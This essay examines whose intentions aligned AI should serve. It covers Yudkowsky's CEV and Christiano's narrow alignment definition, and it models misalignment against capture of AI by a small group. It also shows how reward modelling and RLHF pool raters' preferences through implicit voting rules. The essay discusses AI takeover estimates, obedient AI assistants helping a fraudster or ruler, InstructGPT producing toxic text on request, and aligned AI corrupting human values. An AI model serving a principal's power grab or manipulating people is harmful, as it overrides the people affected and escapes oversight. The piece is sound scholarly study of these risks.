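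The price list was partly a joke and partly fundraising, and it covered one mailing list. It didn't forbid anybody to ask who should control an AI. Yudkowsky's stated worry was that people enjoy arguing about morality so much that they do it instead of working. He blamed evolution, because our political instincts date from tribes of a couple of hundred people, where shouting about politics might have influenced what the tribe did. Still, the rule charged for discussing one half of the subject and left the technical half free. Yudkowsky decided what counted as pointing out a problem and what counted as speculating.

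Keeping the peace and discouraging debate are more closely connected than Yudkowsky suggested in 2004. Arbital compares coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) to an agreement between two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither will let the other program his own figure into an AI, and neither wants to use the average, but both can agree to have the AI weigh the evidence and reach its own conclusion. Arbital adds that this is easier before the AI has produced an answer, or if it never tells them the answer. Similarly, people can accept an equal vote in CEV as long as they don't know whether they will lose by it, but some would learn that they will from a detailed argument about the likely result.

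It is doubtful that equal votes would keep the peace. A reader's comment below the Arbital account lists other rules that people could propose. Carol, who is rich, wants to weight people by their current influence. Dennis, who is old-fashioned in this version, wants to count everyone who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, wants to count future generations. The commenter then objects that if the aim is to stop people fighting, it would be more natural to give each person enough influence to remove any incentive to defect. Equal votes would give almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved a reason to defect, because they would lose a great deal of power, and they are the people best placed to refuse.

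A reply to the comment points to sections the author has added on this subject, one of which makes a concession to the project's contributors. After the AI works out what everyone on Earth would want, it would work out what the contributors would want, weighting them by how much they contributed. The contributors' improved selves would then vote yes or no on the result for humanity. They could block an outcome they found horrible but couldn't write one of their own. This veto guards against a selfish majority and may reassure investors, but only the people who paid for the machine would have it.

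A bigger change in the Arbital account is that CEV is now considered too difficult for anyone's first superintelligence, so a project should save it for the second. The first should carry out limited tasks, including some decisive act that removes the immediate danger of extinction. Somebody has to give it those tasks, and the obvious candidates are the people who built it. The answer "all of humanity" therefore doesn't apply while a small group has sole control of the most powerful machine in the world. Everyone else has to rely on an earlier promise to run CEV afterwards and on whatever checks people have set up by then.

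*CEV*, a utilitarian critique of Yudkowsky's proposal for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), dismisses it as a moral philosopher's dream. The paper argues that power politics, economics and Darwinian selection decide what happens in the world, so CEV will almost certainly never happen. That may be too hasty, because a small project that reached superintelligence first could in principle do whatever it liked. The outcome would then depend on who ran the project. Yudkowsky had a considered answer to what a well-meaning builder should do, but much less to offer on how to make sure the builder is well-meaning.

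### Less urgent, and a different kind of work

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Christiano preferred a narrow definition because a broader one would bring in many subproblems that he thought were much less urgent and would probably need totally different techniques. He gave this reason in one sentence and didn't argue for either claim there. If both claims are true, it makes sense to give the urgent part its own name and its own researchers.

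The sentence doesn't quite cover the "whose intentions" question. It directly follows a discussion of an AI's moral and psychological errors, such as being wrong about what its operator, H, would like. Choosing H is neither one of those errors nor one of the philosophical problems the post sets aside. A reader could easily assume that the choice was included, and Christiano may have assumed so too, but he gave no reason for postponing this political question, as he did for the philosophical ones.

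The distinction matters because there is a good argument for postponing the philosophical questions, but it doesn't apply to the political one. An aligned AI would try to clear up its own mistakes about H. It would ask her when the answer seemed worth the interruption, and would presumably help her think through harder questions if she wanted to. People could therefore leave many errors in place at the start and expect the AI to help fix them later. But if the error is that H is the wrong person, an AI that tries to do what H wants has no reason to correct it, and will help H stay in charge if she means to.

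His claim about techniques is more plausible for both kinds of question. Knowing how to train a neural network doesn't help anyone decide how to divide authority over it, and a constitutional lawyer probably can't find the flaw in a reward model. This is a good reason for different people to do the two jobs, but not for doing one job after the other, since they can work at the same time.

Whether the question could wait depended partly on how much time was left. In *AMA*, a written question session in spring 2021, Christiano (2021) gave 2065 as his median date for an economic transformation in which world output doubles every four years, with perhaps a 25 percent chance of it by 2040. On those odds, a researcher could reasonably spend a decade on the technical problem first. But Christiano also told Filan that year that it would probably take between one and five years to get from AI that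 doubles human productivity to AI that makes human labour obsolete. Legislatures, courts and treaties rarely settle anything large in that time, so someone who planned to take up the question of control once AI was visibly transforming the economy would be starting far too late, even on Christiano's relatively relaxed timetable.

### Techniques for any principal

In the same question session, somebody asked Christiano which important ideas in alignment research still lacked a public write-up. His answer included his own thinking on questions like "aligned with whom", and his reasons for believing it good to try to separate alignment techniques from decisions about values and about how to combine people's preferences. He added in brackets that this position was "surprisingly controversial".

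This shows that by the spring of 2021 the researcher who wrote the field's best-known definition had thought about who H should be, held a view about how researchers should handle the question, and knew that some people disagreed with him. But little of his reasoning was public. Three years after publishing the definition, he hadn't written up the argument for its most contentious feature.

His reasons have to be inferred. Presumably he believed that getting an AI to try to do what H wants is much the same task whoever H is. People will also go on disagreeing about values for a long time, so researchers who waited for agreement would never start. If the technique doesn't depend on the answer, they can develop it now, and society can choose the principal by whatever means it thinks legitimate. This position is somewhat modest, since a dozen computer scientists in San Francisco have no business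 deciding what the rest of the world should value, and such a technique would leave that choice to others.

The argument depends on techniques being neutral between principals, which theory and experiment would have to establish. Neutrality would also have a drawback because, as Askell and her colleagues pointed out in the same year, an oppressor could use the technique too. Decoupling leaves the choice of principal to somebody else. The hope is that a legislature or a public vote will decide, but whoever owns the computers could just as easily do so.

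Some of Christiano's other answers suggest why this worried him less than it might have. Asked about his plans for life after the Singularity, he said he expected many humans to keep taking part in a shared process of working out what they want and how to govern the universe. He thought basically everyone now alive would get a future they were excited about, because it would take few resources to arrange and many people care a lot about it. This forecast is reasonable if power stays spread out, but if one person commands all the machines, whether it comes true depends on what that person cares about.

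Christiano recognized the danger that a small group of humans could use AI to take over the rest of the world. He raised it himself when a questioner asked how likely it was that AI would gain the skills needed for success in politics or war before those needed to speed up the world economy. Christiano took the question to be about AI that would make such a takeover possible, and he guessed about 10 percent, after warning that he was making up all such figures on the spot. The figure is his estimate of the chance that those skills come first, not that anyone succeeds in a takeover. He also noted that taking over the world has a practical advantage over transforming its economy, since fewer people need to use the technology.

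Christiano did not raise the question of whose intentions AI would serve where one would most expect it. When another questioner asked which problems outside technical alignment deserved work, he mentioned rash commitments that people might make through AI, arguments by AI that could distort humanity's collective thinking, and computer security, among others. He also favoured better institutions, and norms for monitoring and enforcing agreements about AI, but said he had no detailed views on them. In the interview with Filan, he said that AI systems would by default be running most of the militaries that mattered, including doing the jobs of people who take orders to blow up a city. He saw this as a reason to worry about soldiers who don't want what we want, but didn't mention the danger of an army that obeyed its ruler in everything.

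### How much of the loss is misalignment?

Christiano called the expected loss from misalignment one of the worst things facing humanity, but "a minority" of the total amount by which he expected humanity to fall short of its potential. In December 2021 he told Filan that failure to align AI made the future perhaps 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation, a figure that already allowed for the chance that nothing goes wrong. If alignment failed as badly as possible, he thought humanity would lose close to 100 percent of its potential.

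He also described two other kinds of AI risk. Much faster change could bring wars and other crises within a few years instead of centuries, though he thought these would largely be problems for a later civilisation run by AI systems. He was more frightened that humanity might reason its way to bad values, with AI doing much of the thinking, and then be content with the result. In the question session, Christiano had said he would probably work on that kind of drift in people's collective preferences if he thought alignment risk were less severe.

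Christiano gave a similar breakdown in 2023, after the period covered here. According to *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, he put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46 percent. AI takeover accounted for 22 percentage points of this, so he attributed more than half of the risk to other causes.

So his case for working on alignment couldn't rest on its being the largest part of the problem. A simple model helps to show what it could rest on. Give a good future the value 1. Let *p* be the probability that the most powerful AI is misaligned, and suppose that this loses everything, at a cost of 1. If the AI is aligned, suppose there is a probability of 0.3 that one person or a small group captures it, and that this costs 0.8, because life goes on but nearly everyone loses any say in it. The figures for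 capture are invented. The expected loss is then

*p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.3 × 0.8 = *p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.24.

| Probability of misalignment | Loss from misalignment | Loss from capture | Total loss | Share due to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 19% |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.192 | 0.392 | 49% |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.216 | 0.316 | 68% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.238 | 0.248 | 96% |

People in the field disagreed about which part of this table applied to them. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* recalled that in 2017 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours put the risk of a severe, even existential catastrophe from machine intelligence at between 1 and 10 percent over the next century. The commenter, who had heard privately from researchers, believed that more than 80 percent of specialists would have put it above 10 percent. If a maximal failure means losing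 nearly everything, Christiano's expected loss of 10 to 20 percent corresponds to a *p* of about 0.1 to 0.2, or somewhat more if many failures would be only partial.

At *p* = 0.5, the case for working on alignment first is strong. Cutting the probability of misalignment by ten percentage points lowers the total loss by 0.076, while the same cut to the probability of capture lowers it by only 0.04. Half the time there is no obedient AI to capture, so precautions against capture are wasted. This is a numerical version of Yudkowsky's argument about al-Qaeda, which gets stronger as *p* approaches 1.

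At *p* = 0.1 the two gains are nearly equal, at 0.076 and 0.072, and below *p* = 0.05 reducing the risk of capture by a point is worth more. The comparison also changes if effort reduces each risk by the same proportion. Halving a 10 percent chance of misalignment gains 0.038, but halving the 30 percent chance of capture gains 0.108, nearly three times as much. Nobody knew in 2018 how much a year of research would reduce either risk. A technical researcher might reasonably have thought that he could reduce misalignment and had no idea how to reduce capture. That is a sound reason for him to work on alignment, but it doesn't justify the whole field neglecting capture.

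Progress on alignment also makes capture matter more. As *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in the table, the total loss halves, but the loss from capture rises from 0.12 to 0.216, because there are more futures in which somebody has an AI worth capturing. Researchers who expect to solve alignment should therefore want work on capture to be well under way by the time they do. If they postpone that work until alignment is solved, the danger from capture will have grown, and they may have only a few years left to deal with it.

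Someone who thought capture very unlikely could still ignore it. With *p* at 0.15, in the middle of Christiano's range, and the loss from capture still at 0.8, capture makes up less than a tenth of the total loss only if its probability is below about 2.5 percent. People may have believed in 2018 that it was that low, but this would have been a strong claim about politics, and neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano defended anything like it when giving these reasons.

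None of this makes alignment research harmful. In the model, each point cut from *p* replaces a certain loss of 1 with an expected loss equal to the probability of capture times the loss from capture. Alignment work does harm only if that product exceeds 1. If the loss from capture is 0.8, the product can't exceed 1, since even certain capture would leave a fifth of the value that misalignment would destroy. If the probability of capture is 0.3, the loss from capture would have to be above 3.3, which means a captured future would be far worse than no future.

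Some people do take such futures seriously. In a 2023 note on the Arbital account, Yudkowsky considered people who would prefer to create a hell for everyone but themselves, and supposed that hell was 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1, capture by such a person would mean a loss of 101, and a 1 percent probability of it would be enough to make alignment research harmful. Most would-be dictators want palaces and obedience, which would do much less harm, but anyone who thinks cruelty on that scale is a realistic possibility should find it much harder to defend a policy of putting alignment first.

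The model also leaves out how alignment research affects when powerful AI arrives, though Christiano saw a danger there. A questioner asked him to imagine that a hundred years from now his research had clearly turned out bad for the long-term future, and to explain what had happened. Christiano gave five possibilities, which he didn't claim were exhaustive. He might have crowded out better researchers, persuaded people of false conclusions, given cover to irresponsible projects, or made people worry too little about alignment. His techniques might also have hastened catastrophically risky AI, perhaps by leading developers to expect that they could actually benefit from it. He didn't list the possibility that his techniques had worked as intended but served the wrong person.

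## Whether alignment techniques are neutral about whom they serve

Christiano's case for building the technique first and choosing the principal later requires the technique to work for whoever is chosen. Reward modelling is a good test of this. Leike and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a general route to alignment and said explicitly that it was neutral about whom it served. Companies later used it to train chatbots, and researchers have learned a good deal about what happens when the people giving feedback disagree.

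### How reward modelling works

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to a question about pensions, but most people can say which of two answers is better. A company that uses reward modelling shows raters a question and two answers from its chatbot, and each rater marks the better one. Engineers then train the reward model to predict those choices. It gives every answer *y* a score *r*(*y*). The usual formula, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

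P(a rater prefers *y* to *z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is *r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*).

Raters should split evenly between two answers with equal scores. If one answer scores 1 point higher, about 73 percent of raters should prefer it, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88 percent should. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible.

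The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot's writing from changing too much from what it was before this training. The raters are usually no longer involved at this stage, so the reward model's scores replace their judgments on questions they never saw. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

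Leike and colleagues claimed that their approach was agnostic about ethical theory, the user's preferences and the legal or social framework, provided that somebody could supply enough feedback. They allowed that some preferences might need more feedback than others.

The claim is plausible because neither of the method's assumptions depends on the user's character. Leike and colleagues assumed that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that judging a result is often easier than producing it. A fraudster's intentions are about as easy to learn as anyone else's, and he can often judge a scam letter more easily than he can write one.

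*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives some support to the view that alignment techniques are neutral about whom they serve. The researchers used a public dataset in which raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on all the data, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, each paired with a safe answer and a harmful one. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher 52.4 percent of the time, compared with 3.7 percent for the model trained on harmlessness and 25.1 percent for the model trained on everything. The same method produced reward models with very different preferences, depending on the training data.

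### Gabriel's doubts

Gabriel (2020), writing from DeepMind, challenged this kind of neutrality in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. He used the name "simple thesis" for the idea that researchers can solve the technical problem in a way that lets people load whatever values they like later. He observed that people who hold it sometimes also tacitly assume that the philosophical questions can wait.

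Gabriel's doubts about neutrality start with reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect as much reward as it can over time. This is close to utilitarianism, which tells people to produce as much happiness as they can, so he expected theories of that kind to be the easiest to build in. Other moral ideas fit less well. Some theories hold that people should have enough of certain goods, and that having more than enough adds nothing. Rights can't be added up at all, because a person's right not to be tortured holds however many people would enjoy the torture. Gabriel thought it might be difficult to guarantee respect for rights in a system that mainly maximises something. Kant's ethics would be harder still, since it requires an agent to understand and test reasons.

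He did not reject the simple thesis, but he wrote that "it seems possible" that researchers' methods will influence which values they can encode. He also thought the thesis might survive as a design goal, in which case researchers who want technology open to many values would have to work towards it deliberately. Kenton and colleagues made the point more practically a year later, noting that data about people's instructions, choices or well-being differ in cost and reliability, so the choice of target can affect which technique is feasible.

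This is only a partial objection to postponing the "whose intentions" question. Gabriel's examples concern kinds of value, and if rights are hard to teach, they are hard to teach whether the AI serves a parliament or a dictator. But a parliament may want them more than a dictator does. A dictator who wants to find every dissident has an aim that is easy to maximise, while a constitutional government wants its officials to keep to the rules even when breaking them would get results. If Gabriel is right, maximising techniques may suit the dictator better. He didn't draw that conclusion, and it is speculative, since the reward model trained on harmlessness had evidently learned some restraint.

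Most of the possible alignment targets that Gabriel listed, and that Kenton and colleagues borrowed, would not reliably stop an AI from serving a bad principal. An assistant aligned with the instructions or intentions of the employer who defrauds pensioners would write the letters, and so would one that inferred her preferences from her past choices. Using her informed preferences wouldn't help much either because, as Gabriel noted, a rational, well-informed person can still want to hurt others. Serving her interests might rule out the fraud if she is likely to go to prison for it. Only alignment with values could require the assistant to consider the pensioners for their own sake, but Gabriel's definition lets either the individual or society say what those values are, and the pensioners are no better off if the employer decides.

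He also considered whether machines could avoid the problem by learning morality from examples. He argued that somebody would still have to decide which expert the machine should imitate, or whose behaviour to include in the data and whether to leave out sociopaths. A company that uses reward modelling makes a similar choice whenever it hires raters.

### One hundred raters

Leike and colleagues considered only a single user, but companies pool the judgments of many people. Suppose 100 raters compare three answers, and 51 raters rank A over B over C, while 49 rank B over C over A. A beats both B and C by 51 votes to 49, so majority rule picks A.

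The Borda count, which the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda promoted in the eighteenth century, gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a last. B wins with 149 points, against 102 for A and 49 for C. A bare majority ranks A first, but everyone else ranks A last, while nobody ranks B last.

A reward model trained on these raters would also rank B first. If every pair comes up equally often and each comparison goes to a random rater, the best-fitting scores are about 0 for A, 0.71 for B and −0.80 for C. Those scores predict that 67 percent of raters prefer B to A, although only 49 percent do. The formula gives each answer a single score, so it can't match all three results at once. It understates B's unanimous win over C and offsets this by overstating B's result against A. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its real one, and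 the average win rate is the Borda count on a different scale.

Further training exaggerates the result. In the idealised case, it multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(*βr*), where *β* is larger when the penalty for drifting is weaker. Although 51 of the 100 raters preferred A, a chatbot that starts out giving the three answers equally often ends up giving B 58 percent of the time with *β* = 1 and 97 percent with *β* = 5.

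Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the general result that, for a finite set of answers, the reward model scores one answer above another exactly when the first has the higher Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and a small penalty on extreme scores, which guarantees a single best fit. It also assumes that the model has no information about who made each choice. The theorem covers the order of the scores but not the size of the gaps between them.

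Real training breaks several of these conditions. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that a reward model limited to simple scoring formulas can rank two answers the wrong way round even when every rater agrees about them. Such a model could in principle rank C above B even if all 100 raters preferred B. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues, who found that RLHF does respect majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. The voting rule a company applies therefore depends on details, such as how it collects labels, that its engineers may never have thought of as voting.

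| What happens to the 100 raters' judgments | Winner |
|---|---|
| The company pools all the comparisons and fits the scores to them | B |
| The company takes a majority vote on each pair first, then fits the scores | A |
| The company never shows the raters answer C | A |
| The 51 raters who like A pretend to rank B last | A |

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects take the majority vote first and treat the minority's choices as noise. This amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the example, an engineer who does this just to clean the data changes the winner without meaning to. Leaving out C also changes the winner, although C is nobody's favourite and loses to B on every ballot, so whoever chooses the answers on offer also has some power over the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can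 gain by misreporting their preferences, as the last row shows. If the 51 claim to rank A over C over B, A gets 102 points, C gets 100 and B gets 98.

People disagree about which answer should win. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring answers that are broadly acceptable, and mention the old complaint that it rewards blandness. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which the Borda count picks red as a group's favourite colour even though three of its five members rank blue first, and treats this as a defect. Someone who values compromise may think red should win, and better statistics won't resolve that disagreement.

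Although the theorem dates from 2023, anyone who had looked into the subject in 2018 could have learned that pooling feedback means choosing a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity behind the theorem to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry's work in the 1950s, and Condorcet described voting cycles in 1785.

### What Harsanyi and Arrow proved

Two theorems from economics come up regularly in discussions of whom AI should serve. John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, from 1955, assumes that each person has consistent preferences over gambles as well as over certain outcomes. This lets an economist give each outcome a number, its utility, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average. Harsanyi assumed that society's preferences are consistent in the same way, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member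 is. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

*W* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ.

If society must also prefer any change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, every weight is positive. An AI that acts consistently for a group and respects its unanimous wishes therefore has to behave as if it were adding up the members' weighted utilities.

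To use the formula, people need to know how strongly each person feels, which they can't learn from rankings. Suppose each rater's utilities run from 0 for the worst answer to 1 for the best, and every rater has equal weight. If the 51 value B at 0.9, B beats A by 94.9 to 51. If they value B at 0.01, A wins by 51 to 49.51, even though the rankings are the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method working only from such comparisons can always recover the order of average utilities. Their example is a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. A chatbot trained on their feedback leaves the grants out, which slightly pleases the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

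Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, either. All of its conditions still hold if the machine's owner has a weight of a billion and everyone else has a weight of 1.

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, first published in 1950, uses rankings alone. Arrow assumed at least three options and a finite number of people, and asked for a rule with these properties:

- It turns every possible combination of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking.
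- It ranks one option above another whenever everybody does.
- Its verdict on two options depends only on how people rank those two.

He proved that the only rules that meet all three requirements are dictatorships, in which the group always shares one particular person's strict preferences. Majority rule fails the first requirement, as the case of Ana, Ben and Chloe showed. The Borda count fails the last, which is why the 51 raters could change the verdict on A and B by moving C.

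*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem and a related theorem by Amartya Sen to RLHF. Sen showed that a rule which handles every combination of preferences and respects unanimous ones can guarantee at most one person the final say over their own private affairs. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) warns that differences between social choice and RLHF may affect how such theorems carry over. For instance, voters choose from a fixed list, while a reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) mentions one way around Arrow's result, Harsanyi's assumption that one person's utility can be compared with another's.

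Neither theorem settles who holds power. Arrow's "dictator" is a voter whose preferences always determine the result of a voting rule, and he need not have any political power. An actual dictator can ignore the result of any voting rule. He could commission a flawless Borda count of the whole population's wishes and then train the AI on his own wishes instead. Harsanyi and Arrow both assumed that someone would apply the rule and abide by it.

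### Whom InstructGPT was aligned to

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the practice and introduces InstructGPT, a version of the company's GPT-3 language model trained by the method above. A section headed "Who are we aligning to?" answers that question with unusual frankness.

The company hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. It chose them partly for how well they handled sensitive material in a screening test and partly for how often their labels matched the researchers'. The contractors whose judgments were used in training agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, and a separate group whose judgments were kept out of training agreed 77.3 percent of the time. To save money, the company had only one contractor label most comparisons, so it usually couldn't see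 where its raters disagreed.

The researchers also influenced the model by writing the labelling instructions and settling hard cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers influenced it by supplying the prompts, and they might want things that their own users don't, such as a chatbot that keeps people on a website for as long as possible. Most customers had joined from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, which biased the group towards people connected to the company.

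"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (OpenAI, 2022) reports a way to align a model with a specific group of people for a specific application. It doesn't claim that OpenAI's contractors, customers or researchers were the right group, and it says it is impossible to train a system that matches everyone's preferences at once. It suggests building models that different groups could adapt to their own values, but notes that such models might still affect people outside the group.

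This partly supports Leike and colleagues. OpenAI could run the method without deciding whose preferences ought to count, and could presumably have run it again with different contractors. But it had to use somebody's preferences, and the ones it used first shaped the model it released. Lambert and colleagues quote the 2018 claim of neutrality and add that the organisation building an application is responsible for saying whose preferences it includes and how it weighs them. They also complain that developers have rarely released their reward models, which makes it hard for outsiders to check.

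The researchers who trained InstructGPT thought its greatest limitation might be that it usually followed users' instructions, even when this could cause harm in the real world. When they told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The training had therefore also made it more useful to users who wanted toxic text.

### Operators and everyone else

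Better training can't be relied on to stop an AI system from harming society. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) gives the example of Mark, who builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network. The system increases political polarisation. If this dismays Mark, he gave the system too narrow a goal. Korinek and Balwit call this a failure of direct alignment, and better engineering might help him. If he learns about the polarisation and carries on regardless, the system is doing what he wants, and the failure is one of social alignment. The system and its effects are the same in both cases, and only Mark's attitude differs.

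Korinek and Balwit analyse the second case as an externality, the economists' term for an effect on people who never agreed to it and receive no compensation. Society deals with externalities through measures such as taxes, prohibitions and informal norms, most of which put pressure on the operator. Korinek and Balwit also suggest imposing some norms directly on AI systems, so that those norms would hold even if the operator preferred to ignore them.

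Because of Arrow's theorem, Korinek and Balwit don't expect society to have a complete ranking of everything an AI might do. They call a system socially aligned if it never goes against the preferences on which people broadly agree. Among the 100 raters, everybody prefers B to C, so such a system wouldn't choose C when it could choose B. It could choose either A or B, and politics would have to settle the choice between them. Korinek and Balwit also consider an operator who sincerely tries to serve everyone. If his idea of what society wants is wrong, or if society changes its mind, he becomes a dictator, and they think this is a serious risk wherever no democratic process can correct him.

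Years later, many researchers still left the target of alignment vague. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviewed 281 papers from 2022 to 2025 in a large archive of research on language processing. Annotators read the titles and abstracts and labelled the behaviour each paper aimed to produce, such as safety or fairness. The most common label was "underspecified". Abstracts leave a lot out, so this result probably overstates how vague the papers were. But Dönmez and Falenska also read many of the papers more closely, and found that they often didn't make clear which population's judgments mattered or why.

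Even when developers leave the target vague, training still involves a choice about whom the model serves. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a model trained on the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors follows an implicit rule for combining preferences, and that the result isn't what society prefers. Hiring a more varied group would only partly solve the problem. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) reports a 2024 proof that a single reward model can't be fair to every group when the groups differ enough.

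### Working for anyone and favouring no one

An alignment technique can be neutral in two senses. It is portable if it works for any principal, and its spread is even-handed if it gives no principal an advantage over the others. Leike and colleagues claimed only that their method was portable, and the evidence mostly supports that claim, apart from Gabriel's worry about rights and the difficulties with pooling.

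A technique that works equally well for any principal can still favour some principals over others. Suppose, using invented figures, that a pension fraud needs ten clerks, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of refusing or going to the police. The employer has only about an 11 percent chance of getting ten willing clerks. An honest employer always gets them, because her clerks have nothing to object to. If both employers instead use AI assistants that always obey, the dishonest employer's chance of a willing staff rises from 11 percent to 100, while the honest employer's stays at 100. The same reasoning applies to a ruler and his soldiers.

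The resources a technique requires also affect who can use it. OpenAI's researchers reported that training GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a measure of total computation, and that the main training run for the largest InstructGPT model had taken 60, or less than 2 percent as much. They reasonably presented this as good news, since companies are more likely to adopt a safety technique that costs them little. But only someone who already had GPT-3 could train the model with so little additional computation. The need for enough feedback also favours principals who can afford it.

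LaCroix argues more broadly that power imbalances grow as AI systems become more general and companies deploy them more widely. His argument, like the example of the clerks, is based on the structure of the situation, and he doesn't measure who has gained.

A researcher who wants to start work before anyone has chosen a principal needs only a technique that will work whoever the principal turns out to be. If she also thinks publishing the results before then is harmless, she must believe that they will spread even-handedly or that somebody will make sure they do. Leike and colleagues didn't argue for this assumption in 2018, and Askell and her colleagues at Anthropic worried in 2021 about whether it would hold.

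The same technique could restore some of the missing refusals. OpenAI's researchers noted that they could train models to refuse certain requests. If a company sold only assistants that refuse to help with fraud, the dishonest employer would be worse off than he was with human clerks. But this works only while somebody else controls the training, because an employer who can train his own assistants will leave the refusals out.

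## Objections raised by colleagues, and the replies

Colleagues began objecting to Christiano's narrow definition of alignment the year he published it. He and others replied, mostly in comment threads on the forums where alignment researchers discussed unfinished work. These threads are good evidence of what people had noticed, because the participants were trying to persuade each other and had no reason yet to defend their record.

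### Wei Dai and the word "alignment"

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, left a comment under Christiano's 2018 post that several readers found clearer than the post. Researchers had usually tried to define exactly how an AI should behave and then build one that behaved that way. Shah worried that even a slight error in the definition could have very bad results. He read Christiano as dividing the problem differently, into getting an AI to try to help and making it good at helping. He thought the first part was the urgent one, because a well-meaning AI would make mistakes but was much less likely to cause human extinction.

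Dai liked the division but thought there were urgent problems on both sides of it. The competence half included helping people understand their own values better and defending those values against manipulation by other people's AI systems, and he considered both crucial. He added that even using the word "alignment" in Christiano's sense made him feel he was agreeing to Christiano's priorities.

Christiano largely conceded the point. He wrote that it was bad "to use a definitional move to try to implicitly prioritize or deprioritize research", and that he shouldn't have called the excluded problems much less urgent or said that they needed totally different techniques. The sentence in the post that made those claims contained its only reason for keeping the definition narrow. He now said it wasn't obvious that alignment mattered more than the problems Dai had in mind, but he still wanted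 a separate name for alignment so that people could work on each problem and compare their importance.

Christiano withdrew the sentence, though not necessarily the belief behind it, and Shah kept defending the claim about urgency. From then on, Christiano's official position was that the definition identified a topic without ranking it against others. Far fewer people probably saw the concession than the definition, since researchers who quote a definition seldom quote the comments below it.

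The two men also disagreed about what a broader definition would include. Dai preferred one from the Arbital website, which covered the whole subject of developing advanced AI so that running it produces good outcomes. Christiano asked whether this included making an AI better at predicting the world, and complained that it included many problems people would have even without AI. Dai suggested limiting it to problems that AI makes much worse or that a change in AI design might best solve. Power concentration would easily qualify, but neither man mentioned it.

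In a later exchange, Christiano called the Arbital definition extremely bad because nearly everyone thinks their own work leads to good outcomes. He said it would wrongly include, among other things, changes to how people build AI that are meant to address "distributional issues", or who gets what. He allowed that somebody could very reasonably think those issues important to the value of the future, but he did not want work on them to be called alignment.

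### Power that arrives too quickly

Shah thought a well-motivated AI would easily realise that it should help people work out their values, and that it should take no irreversible, high-impact actions in the meantime. If so, people could leave most questions about values until they had such an AI to help.

Dai replied that realising this was easy but helping was much harder. He also doubted that an AI could recognise an irreversible, high-impact action without already knowing what people value. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering might think humanity should devote all its resources to stopping the spread of life through space, and would regard any other use of them as an irreversible loss. An AI that is very unsure which values are right therefore has no obviously safe way to wait.

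He then quoted from a draft about how "aligned" AI systems might unintentionally corrupt human values. They could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up, which he compared to the old problem that power corrupts. They could invent irresistible pleasures. While looking for ways to improve the world, they might in effect search for weak points in human judgment. They might also produce wrong but extremely persuasive moral arguments, either on request or in a sincere attempt to help.

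Shah was less optimistic about defending people against manipulation, because a defender probably has to be very competent and can't take its time. He thought the problem was further away and so less urgent. Dai asked why it was further away. Even if it was, he wanted people working on it already, if only to find out whether it was so hard that the world should delay or stop developing advanced AI.

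Dai's objection came closest in the 2018 thread to a warning about obedient AI, because it pointed to a danger that comes from alignment succeeding. But his draft treats humanity as a single "us". He applied "power corrupts", normally a remark about rulers and what they do to everyone else, to humanity as a whole losing its bearings. Nobody in the exchange asked who Christiano's operator, H, should be. Another critic of the post focused on the word "trying" and asked how wrong an AI could be about a user's wishes before it counted as pursuing something else.

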